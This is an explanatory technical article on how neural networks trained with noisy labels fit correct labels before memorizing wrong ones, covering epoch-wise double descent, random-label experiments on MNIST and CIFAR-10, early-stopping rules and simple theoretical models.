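# How neural networks learn correct labels before memorizing wrong ones, and why test error rises and falls again

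## Wrong labels, memorization and the test-error curve

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or a number from 0 to 9 for a handwritten digit. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights by training the network on examples already labeled with a class. Some of these labels are usually wrong, whether they come from crowd workers or web searches, and researchers call this label noise. Clean examples are training examples with correct labels, and the noise rate is the fraction of training examples that are mislabeled.

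A large network can fit both the correct and the incorrect labels in its training data. It usually fits the correctly labeled examples first and the mislabeled ones later, and its accuracy on new inputs often drops during that later stage. In some very long runs, the accuracy then recovers, so it is not obvious how long to train on imperfect labels. The same problem arises when developers train language models on people's judgments of which of two answers is better.

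### Training, loss and error

Training starts from random weights and repeats one small step many times. The network makes predictions for some training examples, a loss function measures how far those predictions are from the given labels, and the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the update as

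W ← W − η ∂L/∂W

where W stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. This procedure is gradient descent. An epoch is one full pass over the training data. If each step uses all the data at once (full-batch training), an epoch is a single step. Image networks more often take a step after each small batch, so that 50,000 images in batches of 512 make 98 steps per epoch.

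The quantity people care about is the error, the share of examples that the network gets wrong, but gradient descent cannot lower it directly. On a single example the error is either 0 or 1, and, as Cho (2025), in *Machine Learning*, points out, a tiny change in the weights is unlikely to change it, which leaves no slope to follow. The usual substitute is cross-entropy loss. The network computes a score s for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

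q(k) = exp(s(k)) / Σⱼ exp(s(j))

The loss on an example is then −log q(given label), which is about 0.05 when the network assigns the given label a probability of 95% and about 4.6 when it assigns 1%.

The true label does not appear in this formula. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "truck" and a network gives "cat" a probability of 95% and "truck" 1%, its loss is 4.6 even though it classifies the picture correctly. The slope of the loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 for the given class and 0 for the rest. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) uses this form to analyze wrong labels. In this example, the slope is −0.99 for "truck" and +0.95 for "cat", so the next training step on this picture raises the score for "truck" and lowers the score for "cat".

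Training error is the share of training examples on which the network's top class differs from the given label. Test error is the same share on examples not used in training. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning* describes fitting the training labels as only an intermediate goal, with the real goal being accuracy on new inputs from the same source. Engineers often use early stopping, which means ending training at or near the first minimum of the error on a further held-out set, the validation set.

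A network interpolates its training data when it fits nearly all the labels it was given, including the wrong ones. The cutoff for "nearly all" is a convention. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, refer to training error close to zero, while Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, require 99.9% training accuracy.

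### How labels go wrong

The simplest model of label noise is symmetric noise, in which a wrong label replaces the true one with probability p and every wrong class is equally likely. At p = 0.2 with ten classes, a picture of a cat keeps its label 80% of the time and gets each of the nine others about 2.2% of the time. Some experimenters instead draw the new label from all ten classes, including the true one. A tenth of the draws then change nothing, so a nominal rate of 20% makes only 18% of labels wrong. Noise rates below count only labels that are actually wrong.

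Under pair-flip noise, every mislabeled example of a given class gets the same wrong label. For example, a mislabeled 3 is always labeled 4, and a mislabeled 4 is always labeled 5. This crudely imitates the way people confuse certain classes.

In both models, a sharp photograph of a dog and a murky one have the same chance of a wrong label, which is not how people make mistakes. With instance-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the individual picture. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) writes the chance of a given label as P(ỹ | x, y), where y is the true class, ỹ the given label and x the input. Symmetric and pair-flip noise are special cases in which x makes no difference. Islam and colleagues produce instance-dependent noise by degrading the input and letting a pool of classifiers label the result. In one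 example, lowering the contrast of a dog photograph hides the fur and snout until the dog looks like a black cat. In another, specks of noise close the open top of a handwritten 4 until it resembles a 9.

Symmetric errors don't depend on what is in the picture, so a network can reproduce one only by memorizing something about that one example. Instance-dependent errors may follow a pattern, such as dark dogs being labeled "cat", which a network can learn and repeat on new pictures.

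The usual condition for learning from noisy labels is that the true class remains the most common label for every kind of input. With ten classes, symmetric noise meets this condition up to a noise rate of 90%, because the errors are spread over the other nine classes. The limit for pair-flip noise is 50%, because above that rate most pictures of a 3 are labeled 4.

### Counting memorized labels

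In what follows, memorization means that the network predicts a mislabeled training example's given, wrong label. Liu and colleagues sorted the predictions on mislabeled examples into three groups: those that match the true label, those that match the wrong label, and those that match neither. Baygorrea and Gomes write the first two as fractions. If there are m mislabeled training examples, then after epoch t

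memorized fraction M(t) = (number of these examples with prediction = given label) / m

retained fraction R(t) = (number of these examples with prediction = true label) / m

The two need not add up to one, because of the third group.

Neither fraction can be computed from the noisy data alone, because the denominator requires knowing which examples are mislabeled, and R also requires knowing their correct labels. Most experimenters therefore start with a carefully labeled collection, such as MNIST (60,000 training images of handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (50,000 small color photographs in ten classes), change some of the labels themselves and keep the originals. They normally draw the wrong labels once, before training, because labels that changed from epoch to epoch would give the network nothing stable to memorize.

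The given labels alone still allow a cruder check when the noise rate is known. Of 50,000 images with 20% wrong labels, 10,000 are mislabeled. A network that always predicts the truth agrees with the given label on the other 40,000 and nowhere else, so it scores 80%. In general,

training accuracy = (1 − p) × (accuracy on clean examples) + p × M

and since accuracy on the clean examples cannot exceed 100%, anything above 80% has to come from M. A training accuracy of 90% means that the network has memorized at least half of the wrong labels, or 5,000 of them. The inference does not run the other way. A network at 70% could be right on 80% of the clean examples and have memorized 30% of the wrong labels.

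Baygorrea and Gomes trained a small network on MNIST with symmetric noise at this same rate. After epoch 5, its training accuracy was 79.0%, and it predicted the true label for 96.3% of the mislabeled images. After epoch 200, training accuracy was 99.2%, still below the 99.9% they require for interpolation. For that accuracy, the formula gives an M of at least 0.96, and they measured 0.979.

Some of M can be due to chance. A network that mistakes a 4 for a 9 will match the wrong label on any 4 that happens to be labeled 9. This effect is small under symmetric noise. At a 20% noise rate, M was 0.006 after one epoch, of which Baygorrea and Gomes attribute 0.005 to chance. Under pair-flip noise at 40%, M was 0.21 after one epoch and chance accounted for 0.194, so a nonzero M early in training is weak evidence of memorization under this kind of noise.

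A network can match more than 80% of its training labels, even when a random 20% of them are wrong, if no example appears repeatedly with conflicting labels. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem of eight points and a noise rate of 25%. If the training set has eight examples, one per point, a flexible classifier can match every label, including the two wrong ones, and its accuracy against the true labels is then 75%. If the training set has 32 examples, the same point appears several times with conflicting labels, and no classifier can match more than 75% of them. The best classifier then follows the majority label at each point, which is the true one. Image collections resemble the first case, since each picture appears with a single label and differs in some detail from every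 other picture.

### Test error on clean and on noisy labels

Some published curves show test error measured against true labels, while others use test labels with the same noise as the training set. The two error rates look very different, but for symmetric noise, either can be calculated exactly from the other.

Let e be the test error on clean labels, with ten classes and noise rate p. A correct prediction disagrees with the noisy test label whenever that label is wrong, which has probability p. A wrong prediction disagrees with it unless the label has changed to precisely the class that the network predicted, which has probability p/9. Together,

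noisy error = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p/9) = p + e(1 − 10p/9)

With p = 0.15 and e = 0.10, this gives 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.833, or about 0.233, so a network that is wrong on 10% of pictures appears to be wrong on about 23%.

The relation requires the label errors to fall evenly on the nine wrong classes, but the network's own mistakes need not. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove the relation for any classifier and any number of classes. They also trained a network on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise and plotted its noisy accuracy against its clean accuracy after every epoch, and the points lay almost exactly on the predicted line. The relation also requires labels that the network has not trained on. On the training set, the network's predictions depend on the label errors, which is how training accuracy rises above 80%.

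The conversion is linear with a positive slope when p is below 0.9, so both curves reach their minima and maxima at the same epochs, though their scales differ. At p = 0.15, a rise of ten percentage points in clean error becomes a rise of 8.3 points in noisy error.

With pair-flip noise, noisy error can rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose p = 0.4. One network is wrong on 10% of pictures and never confuses a class with its partner, so its noisy error is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46. A second network is wrong on 15%, always predicts the partner class when it is wrong, and matches the noisy label on 40% of those mistakes. Its noisy error is 0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.43, lower than the first network's even though it makes more mistakes. Toner and Storkey prove that symmetric noise is the only kind guaranteed to preserve the ranking for any data and classifiers. They also fitted decision trees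 (classifiers built from chains of yes-or-no questions) to data with 42% pair-flip noise, and the tree that scored best on noisy labels had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. Choosing by noisy accuracy worked much better for a neural network on the same data, since its noisy and clean accuracies peaked at nearly the same epoch, though no theorem guaranteed this.

### The shape of the curve

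When a large network trains on noisy data, its clean test error can go through three stages. It first falls to a minimum during the early-learning phase, when the network fits clean examples and mostly does not fit wrong labels. During the memorization phase that follows, M rises and test error often rises with it. In some runs the error then peaks and falls again, without any change to the data or the training method. The rise and later fall are the error hump, the final fall is the second descent, and Nakkiran and colleagues named the whole pattern epoch-wise double descent.

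In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three plain networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 with 30% symmetric label noise. The deepest fitted only clean examples for the first 100 epochs. From then until about epoch 7,000, it fitted the wrong labels and its test loss rose. The test loss then fell from epoch 7,000 to 100,000. These phases are based on the loss, which may not start rising or falling at the same epoch as the error. The two shallower networks trained for a million epochs and eventually fitted the given labels about as well, but neither showed a second descent, so fitting the wrong labels is evidently not enough to cause one.

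Whether the hump appears also depends on network size and label noise. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained networks for up to 4,000 epochs, test error fell, rose and fell again only in sufficiently large networks. In medium-sized ones it fell and then rose, and in small ones it only fell. Label noise makes the hump bigger. Without added noise, the peak is smaller and easy to miss, according to OpenAI's summary of that work. In an experiment in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the noise eliminated the double descent. Class imbalance is another possible cause. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data* (2025), networks sorted simulated particle collisions into four classes. Their test loss showed double descent when some classes were much more common than others, but not when the classes were equal in size. The unequal dataset was also almost nine times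 larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of imbalance.

The first two phases can also occur in reverse order. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks trained full-batch on arithmetic problems fitted the wrong labels before the right ones.

A short training run can miss the second descent in test error. In the MNIST experiment at 20% noise, test accuracy on clean labels peaked at 97.3%, on average between epochs 5 and 6, and had fallen to 85.5% when training ended at epoch 200. In Kubo and colleagues' experiment, the second descent didn't come until epoch 7,000. If a run ends while test error is still rising, the curve can't show whether the error would have fallen later. Early stopping can also miss a recovery, and Toner and Storkey warn that at noise rates near 5%, the second peak in test accuracy can be higher than the first.

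## Random and partly random labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10

### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a class drawn at random and trained ordinary image networks on the result. One of these, a small version of Google's Inception network with about 1.65 million weights, fitted all 50,000 random labels. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the 10% expected from guessing. Trained the same way on the true labels, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%.

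Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels without any retuning of the training settings. Random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began fitting them sooner than real pictures with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images may be easier to tell apart than photographs of the same class.

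These results were a problem for learning theory, which usually explained good test accuracy by limits on what a model can fit. One measure of those limits is Rademacher complexity. For classifiers h that output +1 or −1, and n training inputs, it is

E[ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where a coin toss sets each σᵢ to +1 or −1. The value is near 0 if no available h matches random labels much better than chance, and 1 if some h can always match all of them. A low value guarantees that test error will be close to training error. Large networks fit random labels, so their value is probably close to 1, and the guarantee is then empty. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) sets out the same reasoning in reverse. If the functions that a network can effectively reach were simple, its training and test error would be close together. Random labels force the test error up, so the training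 error would have to be high too, and it was close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line on which no two coincide, and gives each input a unit that outputs zero for all earlier inputs on the line. The output weights can then be set one at a time, in order, each chosen to fit the next input's label without changing the network's output on earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, this comes to 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of what the small Inception network had. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, but in the experiments gradient descent found weights that fit the labels.

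Another possible explanation was regularization, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. With both turned on, the ImageNet network still matched 91.18% of the random labels. The one exception was AlexNet, an older image network, which failed to fit random CIFAR-10 labels when weight decay was on. On true CIFAR-10 labels, the small Inception network's test accuracy was 89.05% with weight decay and random cropping of the pictures, and 85.75% without them.

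Zhang and colleagues also varied the label noise from none to complete. The networks always fitted the given labels perfectly, and their final test error climbed steadily toward 90% as the noise increased. A network trained on partly random labels therefore learns the remaining signal and also fits the noise. These test errors come from the end of training, so they don't show which labels the network fitted first.

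### How training on real data differs from training on noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) asked whether networks fit real data the same way they fit noise. They used "memorization" loosely, for whatever networks do when trained on noise, and did not compute a memorized fraction. Their noisy datasets had either real pictures with random labels or random pixels in place of the pictures.

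If a network stored each example separately, no example should be easier to learn than another. To test this, researchers trained a fully connected network for one epoch, 100 times, with new starting weights and a new order of examples each time. They then counted how many of the 100 networks got each of 1,000 examples right. If every example had the same 10% chance of being right, nearly all of them would be right in 4 to 16 of the 100 runs. The counts for random pixels did vary about as much as chance would predict. On real data, the networks got many examples right in almost every run and many others wrong in almost every run. For real pictures with random labels, the counts varied much less than for real data, but still more than chance would explain, so the networks were using some shared patterns even there.

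A second test used 1,000 shrunken MNIST digits to measure how strongly each training example influenced the loss later in training. With real digits, a few examples had most of the influence, while with random data, nearly every example mattered.

They also counted the epochs a network needed to reach 100% training accuracy. Adding more examples lengthened training, and the increase was much steeper when some pictures were noise. This makes sense if the network is learning patterns, because a new picture of a truck that resembles earlier trucks needs little extra fitting, while each noise image has to be fitted separately. The experiment used noise in the pictures, so it didn't directly test the effect of wrong labels, but Zhang and colleagues had found that wrong labels slow convergence too.

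To see how complicated the learned function was, Arpit and colleagues introduced the critical sample ratio. A picture x is a critical sample if a tiny change to it can change the predicted class, that is, if there is some x̂ with

predicted class of x̂ ≠ predicted class of x, and |x̂ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ r for every pixel value j

The experiments use an r of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small for a person to notice. The ratio is the share of pictures that are critical. A high ratio means that many pictures lie close to a boundary between classes, so the boundaries must wind densely through the data. The program that searches for x̂ can miss one, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

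On held-out CIFAR-10 pictures, the critical sample ratio rose during training and then leveled off, and it was higher for networks trained on noise than for those trained on real data. When 20% to 80% of the training set had random labels, validation accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still low, and the ratio then rose sharply as the network fitted the remaining labels. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) describes a similar change with a different measure. During memorization, wrong labels spread the training gradients into directions the network had barely used before.

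In the 2017 work, the claim that networks fit clean examples before mislabeled ones is still an inference, though a fairly safe one. If a network does well on new pictures but matches few of its own training labels, most of the labels it hasn't fitted are probably wrong.

Arpit and colleagues also tested regularization by training many networks on CIFAR-10, some with true labels and some with random ones, while varying the type and strength of the regularizer. Dropout could substantially reduce training accuracy on random labels while leaving validation accuracy on real data almost unchanged. It worked best together with adversarial training, which adds images altered slightly to change the network's prediction. These results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks can fit noise despite regularization, but they show that regularization can slow this down a great deal.

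### Tracking the mislabeled pictures themselves

The most direct evidence comes from tracking the mislabeled examples through training. Liu and colleagues did this with ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. They describe drawing the new labels from all ten classes, so only about 36% of all labels would be wrong.

At first, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabeled pictures, even though every training step on those pictures pushed it toward the wrong one. By the end, it predicted the wrong label for most of them. Meanwhile, its accuracy on the clean examples kept improving. Liu and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier goes through the same two stages, so the effect does not depend on many layers.

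In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) found the same sequence after shuffling half of the labels in CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. Their networks first assigned many of the images with shuffled labels to their true classes. Once the networks started to fit the shuffled labels, they did so quickly.

Stephenson and colleagues also examined how each layer's outputs grouped the pictures. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, the mislabeled pictures were grouped by true class about as well as test pictures were. By the end of training, the last layers had regrouped them by their wrong labels, while the early layers had hardly changed. They report that resetting the weights of the final few layers to their values from an earlier epoch could restore test accuracy.

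Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that much of this information can be recovered without resetting anything. They trained networks until they had fitted shuffled labels, then built a simple classifier on the outputs of a single inner layer. For each class, the classifier finds the main directions in which that layer's outputs vary, and it assigns a new picture to the class whose directions are closest in angle. Even when built from the same shuffled labels, the classifier beat the network's own test accuracy in at least one layer in all but one case. For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, it more than doubled the accuracy at one noise level. The network therefore retains part of what it learned early, even after memorization, though its final predictions no longer reflect it.

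### The timing on MNIST, epoch by epoch

Baygorrea and Gomes measured the timing in detail by training a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units on MNIST with symmetric noise. They trained it for 200 epochs, ten times at each noise rate. The table gives averages over the ten runs, where R is the retained fraction and M is the memorized fraction.

| Noise rate | R at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of best test accuracy | M reaches 10% | M reaches 50% | M reaches 90% | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
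|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.963 | 97.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 0.957 | 96.5% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 0.938 | 94.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 0.828 | 86.3% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 | 20.0% |

With 80% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the true digit for 82.8% of the mislabeled images at epoch 5. Among images of each digit, the true label is still the most common, at 20% compared with about 9% for each wrong label, which makes this result less surprising.

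Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, several epochs before M reached 10%, so memorization became easy to see in M only after the best epoch had passed. At the two highest noise rates, final test accuracy was close to the share of training labels that were correct.

The network sometimes predicted a third label for a mislabeled image between predicting the true label and the wrong one it was given. At 80% noise, the share of mislabeled images for which it predicted neither the true label nor the given one rose to 36% around epoch 16 and fell to 3% by the end of training.

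#### Correcting for chance matches

Baygorrea and Gomes estimate how much of M is due to chance by asking what M would be if the network's mistakes had nothing to do with which images were mislabeled. For a 4 labeled 9, the chance of a match is the share of all 4s in the training set that the network calls 9. Averaging over all mislabeled images gives M_chance, and the corrected value is

κ = (M − M_chance) / (1 − M_chance)

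which is 0 when all matches are accidental and 1 when memorization is complete.

For symmetric noise, the correction changes little, and κ reaches 10% between epochs 11 and 12 at all four noise rates. It matters a lot for pair-flip noise at 40%, where nearly all of M after one epoch is due to chance and κ is only about 0.02. Going by M alone, memorization reaches 10% at epoch 1.8 on average, compared with epoch 6.9 after the correction.

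#### When to stop, and which labels to suspect

The same study compared rules for when to stop training by measuring how far test accuracy fell below that of the best epoch. Training to the end gave test accuracy 12.0 percentage points below the best at 20% noise and 66.3 points below at 80%. Choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy on 1,000 held-out images with equally noisy labels gave test accuracy at most 0.4 points below the best at noise rates up to 60%, and 2.0 points below at 80%.

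A rule called Label Wave did about as well without held-out images. It counts how many training images change their predicted class from one epoch to the next and stops training when that count reaches its first minimum. Predictions settle during the early-learning phase and start changing again when memorization begins, so the minimum falls near the best epoch. With the best settings, the rule lost at most 0.2 points at noise levels up to 60% and 1.1 points at 80%.

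Baygorrea and Gomes had hoped to use a different signal, the average "statistical complexity" of the predictions. This is zero when the network gives every class equal probability or is certain of one class, with a maximum in between. Stopping training when the average peaked worked at 20% and 40% noise but lost 31.0 points at 60% and 60.0 points at 80%, where the peak came in the middle of memorization. Under pair-flip noise on MNIST, the peak usually came at epoch 1, and stopping there lost 4.7 points on average. Stopping based on the noisy held-out labels lost 0.7 points, and using Label Wave lost 0.9.

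Loss in the early epochs can also be used to identify labels that are probably wrong. When one mislabeled and one clean image are picked at random, the mislabeled one has the higher average loss over the first ten epochs 99.9% of the time at 20% noise and 97.7% of the time at 80%. Averaging over 50 epochs lowers the figure at 80% noise to 72.2%, because the network has memorized more than half of the wrong labels by then.

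It is unclear how far these numbers carry over to other networks. Baygorrea and Gomes used one small architecture and artificial noise that ignored what each image looked like. They repeated the runs with other training methods and on Fashion-MNIST, which has small pictures of clothing instead of digits. Under symmetric noise, the timing followed the same pattern. They planned these extra runs after seeing the main results and treat them as exploratory. None of the main runs with wrong labels reached interpolation. Runs with a simpler optimizer did, typically between epochs 113 and 122, which left only about 80 epochs to observe what happened next.

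### Simple patterns first, or correct labels first?

These experiments support the claim that networks learn simple patterns before complicated ones, which the critical sample ratio tests, and the claim that they fit correct labels before wrong ones, which R and M measure. The two claims are easy to confuse, but *Fisher Rank Inflation* lists them as separate observations. The second follows from the first only if the correct labels follow simple patterns and the wrong ones don't. Symmetric noise on MNIST or CIFAR-10 comes close to meeting that condition, but there are several ways one claim can be true without the other.

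A network can fit a correct label late in training. In the one-epoch experiment, networks misclassified many real examples in almost every run, even though the labels were not random. An unusual picture with a correct label may need as much individual fitting as a mislabeled one. As Liu and colleagues point out, methods that keep only the examples with a low loss early in training therefore tend to keep the easy ones.

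A network can also match wrong labels early in training. With 40% pair-flip noise, 40% of the images of a 3 are labeled 4, which is a simple pattern. After one epoch, the network was already predicting the partner class for part of each class, whether or not those images were mislabeled, so nearly all of M was due to chance at that point.

Networks can learn a pattern even when every label is wrong. Baygorrea and Gomes trained a network on MNIST with each label replaced by one of the nine incorrect digits. An image of a 3 could have any label except 3, so the labels still carried information about the true class. The network learned to avoid the true digit, and its test accuracy was below chance from the first epoch onward, ending at 0.5%. When they drew the labels from all ten digits instead, the labels carried no such information, and test accuracy was 10.1%. How to interpret other experiments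 therefore depends on whether their labels were all wrong or random.

A network can learn about images even when their labels are completely random. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on new images, and in some settings the first stage helped with the second. The paper's explanation is that the main directions of variation in the weights come to line up with those in the images, which doesn't require correct labels.

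The arithmetic networks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* fitted wrong labels before correct ones, which contradicts the claim that networks learn correct labels first. A three-layer network on MNIST showed a similar order early in full-batch training. The proposed reason is that mislabeled examples can each produce a larger training signal at the start than correctly labeled ones.

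This may not contradict the results of Baygorrea and Gomes. Their network took about 235 training steps per epoch, and full-batch training would need about 235 epochs to take that many. Their first measurement after the untrained starting point came at the end of epoch 1, so they could have missed a brief lead for wrong labels at the start.

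## Two solvable models of why correct labels are fitted first

Gradient descent tends to fit correct labels first because the correctly labeled examples of a class push the weights in a common direction. Researchers have proved this for a few solvable models, which are simple enough to derive the course of training mathematically.

With cross-entropy loss, each example moves the weights in proportion to the gap between the network's prediction and the given label. We call the size of this gap the example's pull. It is near 0 when the network already fits the label and near 1 when the network gives the label almost no probability.

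### Eighty clean labels and twenty flipped ones

Suppose a training set has two classes and 100 examples, 80 with correct labels and 20 with flipped labels, and we count only each example's pull along the direction that separates the classes. Clean examples pull toward the correct separation, and mislabeled ones pull the opposite way. If the network gives the true class the same probability q on every example, each clean example pulls with strength 1 − q and each mislabeled one with strength q.

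| Probability of the true class, q | Total clean pull, 80 × (1 − q) | Total mislabeled pull, 20 × q | Net pull toward the correct separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 19 | −15 |

An untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so the clean examples outweigh the mislabeled ones by 40 to 10. The mislabeled examples slow the network's progress but do not reverse it. The network's predictions on the mislabeled examples move toward their true class, so the loss measured against their wrong labels goes up.

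The pulls cancel at q = 0.8, or more generally at q = 1 − p for a noise rate of p. If the weights could move only in this direction, training would stop there. The network would predict the true class for every example and never memorize a wrong label.

The network memorizes a wrong label by moving its weights in other directions. A photograph has details that no other training picture shares, such as the exact arrangement of pixels in the background. Moving the weights along those details changes the score of that one picture and hardly affects the rest, so the clean examples barely pull against the change. A mislabeled picture with q = 0.8 has a pull of 0.8 in its own direction, which continues at every step until the network predicts the wrong label.

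The shared and individual directions are in a race, and for a linear classifier the start of the race is easy to calculate. Let A be the squared length of the part that each input shares with its class, and B the squared length of the part that belongs to it alone. The first step moves a mislabeled example toward its true class in proportion to 30A, and toward its wrong label in proportion to 0.5B. The true class gains if B is less than 60A. For n examples, the condition is

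n × (1 − 2p) × A > B

More examples, fewer wrong labels and a stronger common pattern all favor the correct labels.

With ten classes, the clean examples don't need to be a majority. Even under 80% symmetric noise, 3 is the most common label for images of a 3. An untrained network gives every digit about 10%, so training on these images initially raises the score for 3 and lowers the scores for the other nine digits. This helps explain the high retained fraction that Baygorrea and Gomes measured at that noise rate.

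### Do real networks behave this way?

Liu and colleagues tracked these pulls in their CIFAR-10 experiment with 40% label noise. The clean examples dominated at first. As the network fitted them, their pulls shrank, and the mislabeled examples began to dominate.

The explanation also requires examples of the same class to pull in similar directions. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, studied this in two-layer networks of infinite width. For ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative, they prove that two inputs at an angle θ have output gradients at an angle φ, where

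cos φ = (1 − θ/π) cos θ + sin θ / (2π)

Identical inputs have identical gradients, and inputs at right angles have gradients about 81° apart. Similar images therefore have similar gradients, and flipping a label reverses the gradient's direction. In simulated clusters and in a two-digit version of MNIST, the combined gradient of the mislabeled examples in a class was initially almost exactly opposite to that of the clean ones. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin conclude that at this stage the wrong labels only shorten each training step. The clean examples stop dominating around the epoch where early stopping would end training.

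The arithmetic networks in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*, which fitted wrong labels first, are a useful test of this explanation. Their main task was addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. Each possible value of a and of b had its own input. Two different problems with the same answer cannot have the same a or the same b, so clean examples of one class have no input in common and no shared direction to reinforce at the start.

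Wrong labels may even have an advantage here. Two correctly labeled problems with the same a always have different answers, so they compete. A wrong label, however, can match the correct answer to another problem with the same a. This advantage would fit the paper's finding that the lead of the wrong labels grows as the noise rate falls, but it does not explain why a network trained on MNIST showed a similar order early in full-batch training.

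### A linear classifier on two clusters

Liu and colleagues proved that early learning and memorization both occur in a linear classifier. Each input x is a list of d numbers drawn from one of two Gaussian clusters, which have centers at +v and −v and standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector v has length 1. The classifier chooses the class by the sign of θ · x, where θ is its weight vector, so the best θ points along v.

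The task is harder than it sounds, because small variations in many coordinates add up. A typical input lies about σ√d from the center of its cluster. With σ = 0.1 and d = 100 coordinates, this distance is 1, the same as the distance from the center to the midpoint between the clusters.

The theorem applies as n and d grow together, with d between (1 − p)n and n. At a noise rate of 20%, each of 10,000 examples would need between 8,000 and 10,000 coordinates. The proof assumes a noise rate of at most 25% for convenience, and Liu and colleagues note that it extends to any rate below 50%. It also requires σ below a threshold that depends on the noise rate. Training starts from a random θ of length 2 and uses a fixed learning rate η below 1.

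Let T be the first step at which θ · v reaches 0.1. Reaching it takes a number of steps at least proportional to 1/η. With probability approaching 1, three things then happen:

- Until T, the direction in which gradient descent moves θ has a cosine of at least 1/6 with v, whereas a random direction in so many dimensions would have a cosine near 0. The retained fraction R rises from about 50% to more than 99.99%.
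- Between the start and T, the pulls of clean examples shrink and those of mislabeled examples grow. The average squared pull changes by at least about 5% in each case.
- If training continues without end, the classifier memorizes every wrong label.

The proof of early learning uses the same arithmetic as the 80/20 example. While θ is only weakly aligned with v, all pulls are close to 0.5, and the gradient is roughly half the average of the inputs, each multiplied by its given label. Along v, this comes to (1 − 2p)/2, or 0.3 per example at 20% noise, which is the net pull of 30 per 100 examples. A small σ keeps random variation from outweighing this pull.

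If some hyperplane (the high-dimensional equivalent of a straight line) separates the inputs according to their given labels, gradient descent on cross-entropy is known to find a separating one eventually. The proof of memorization therefore only has to show that such a hyperplane exists, without following the training steps. One always exists when d is at least n, but with fewer coordinates some labelings of the data are impossible to fit.

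Liu and colleagues bound the chance of getting one of these impossible labelings by assuming the worst case, in which the impossible labelings are the ones with the fewest errors and so the most likely. Even then, there are so few of them that they would include only labelings with up to about n − d errors. With 10,000 examples and 8,500 coordinates, this is 1,500 errors, while 20% noise produces about 2,000, so an impossible labeling is extremely unlikely.

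The theorem describes the beginning and end of training but leaves a large gap in between. With small training steps, the pulls at T are only about 0.45 for each clean example and 0.55 for each mislabeled one. In the 80/20 example, the clean examples' total pull would still be larger, at 36 to 11. The theorem does not show when the mislabeled examples' total pull overtakes that of the clean ones, and it does not cover test error after memorization.

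The two stages also occur outside the conditions of the proof, whose constants require σ to be no more than about 0.005. Liu and colleagues saw them in a simulation with σ = 0.1, 40% of labels flipped and only 50 examples of 100 coordinates each.

### An earlier proof for networks with one hidden layer

*Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) had already proved that a network with one hidden layer can ignore wrong labels early in training. The inputs form K tight clusters, and all inputs in a cluster have the same true label. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1, and the loss is the squared difference between output and label.

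Let δ be the smallest gap between the labels of two classes. If at most a fraction δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong and the network is wide enough, it predicts the true label for every training example after at most on the order of K steps. For two classes labeled −1 and 1, up to 25% of the labels in each cluster can be wrong.

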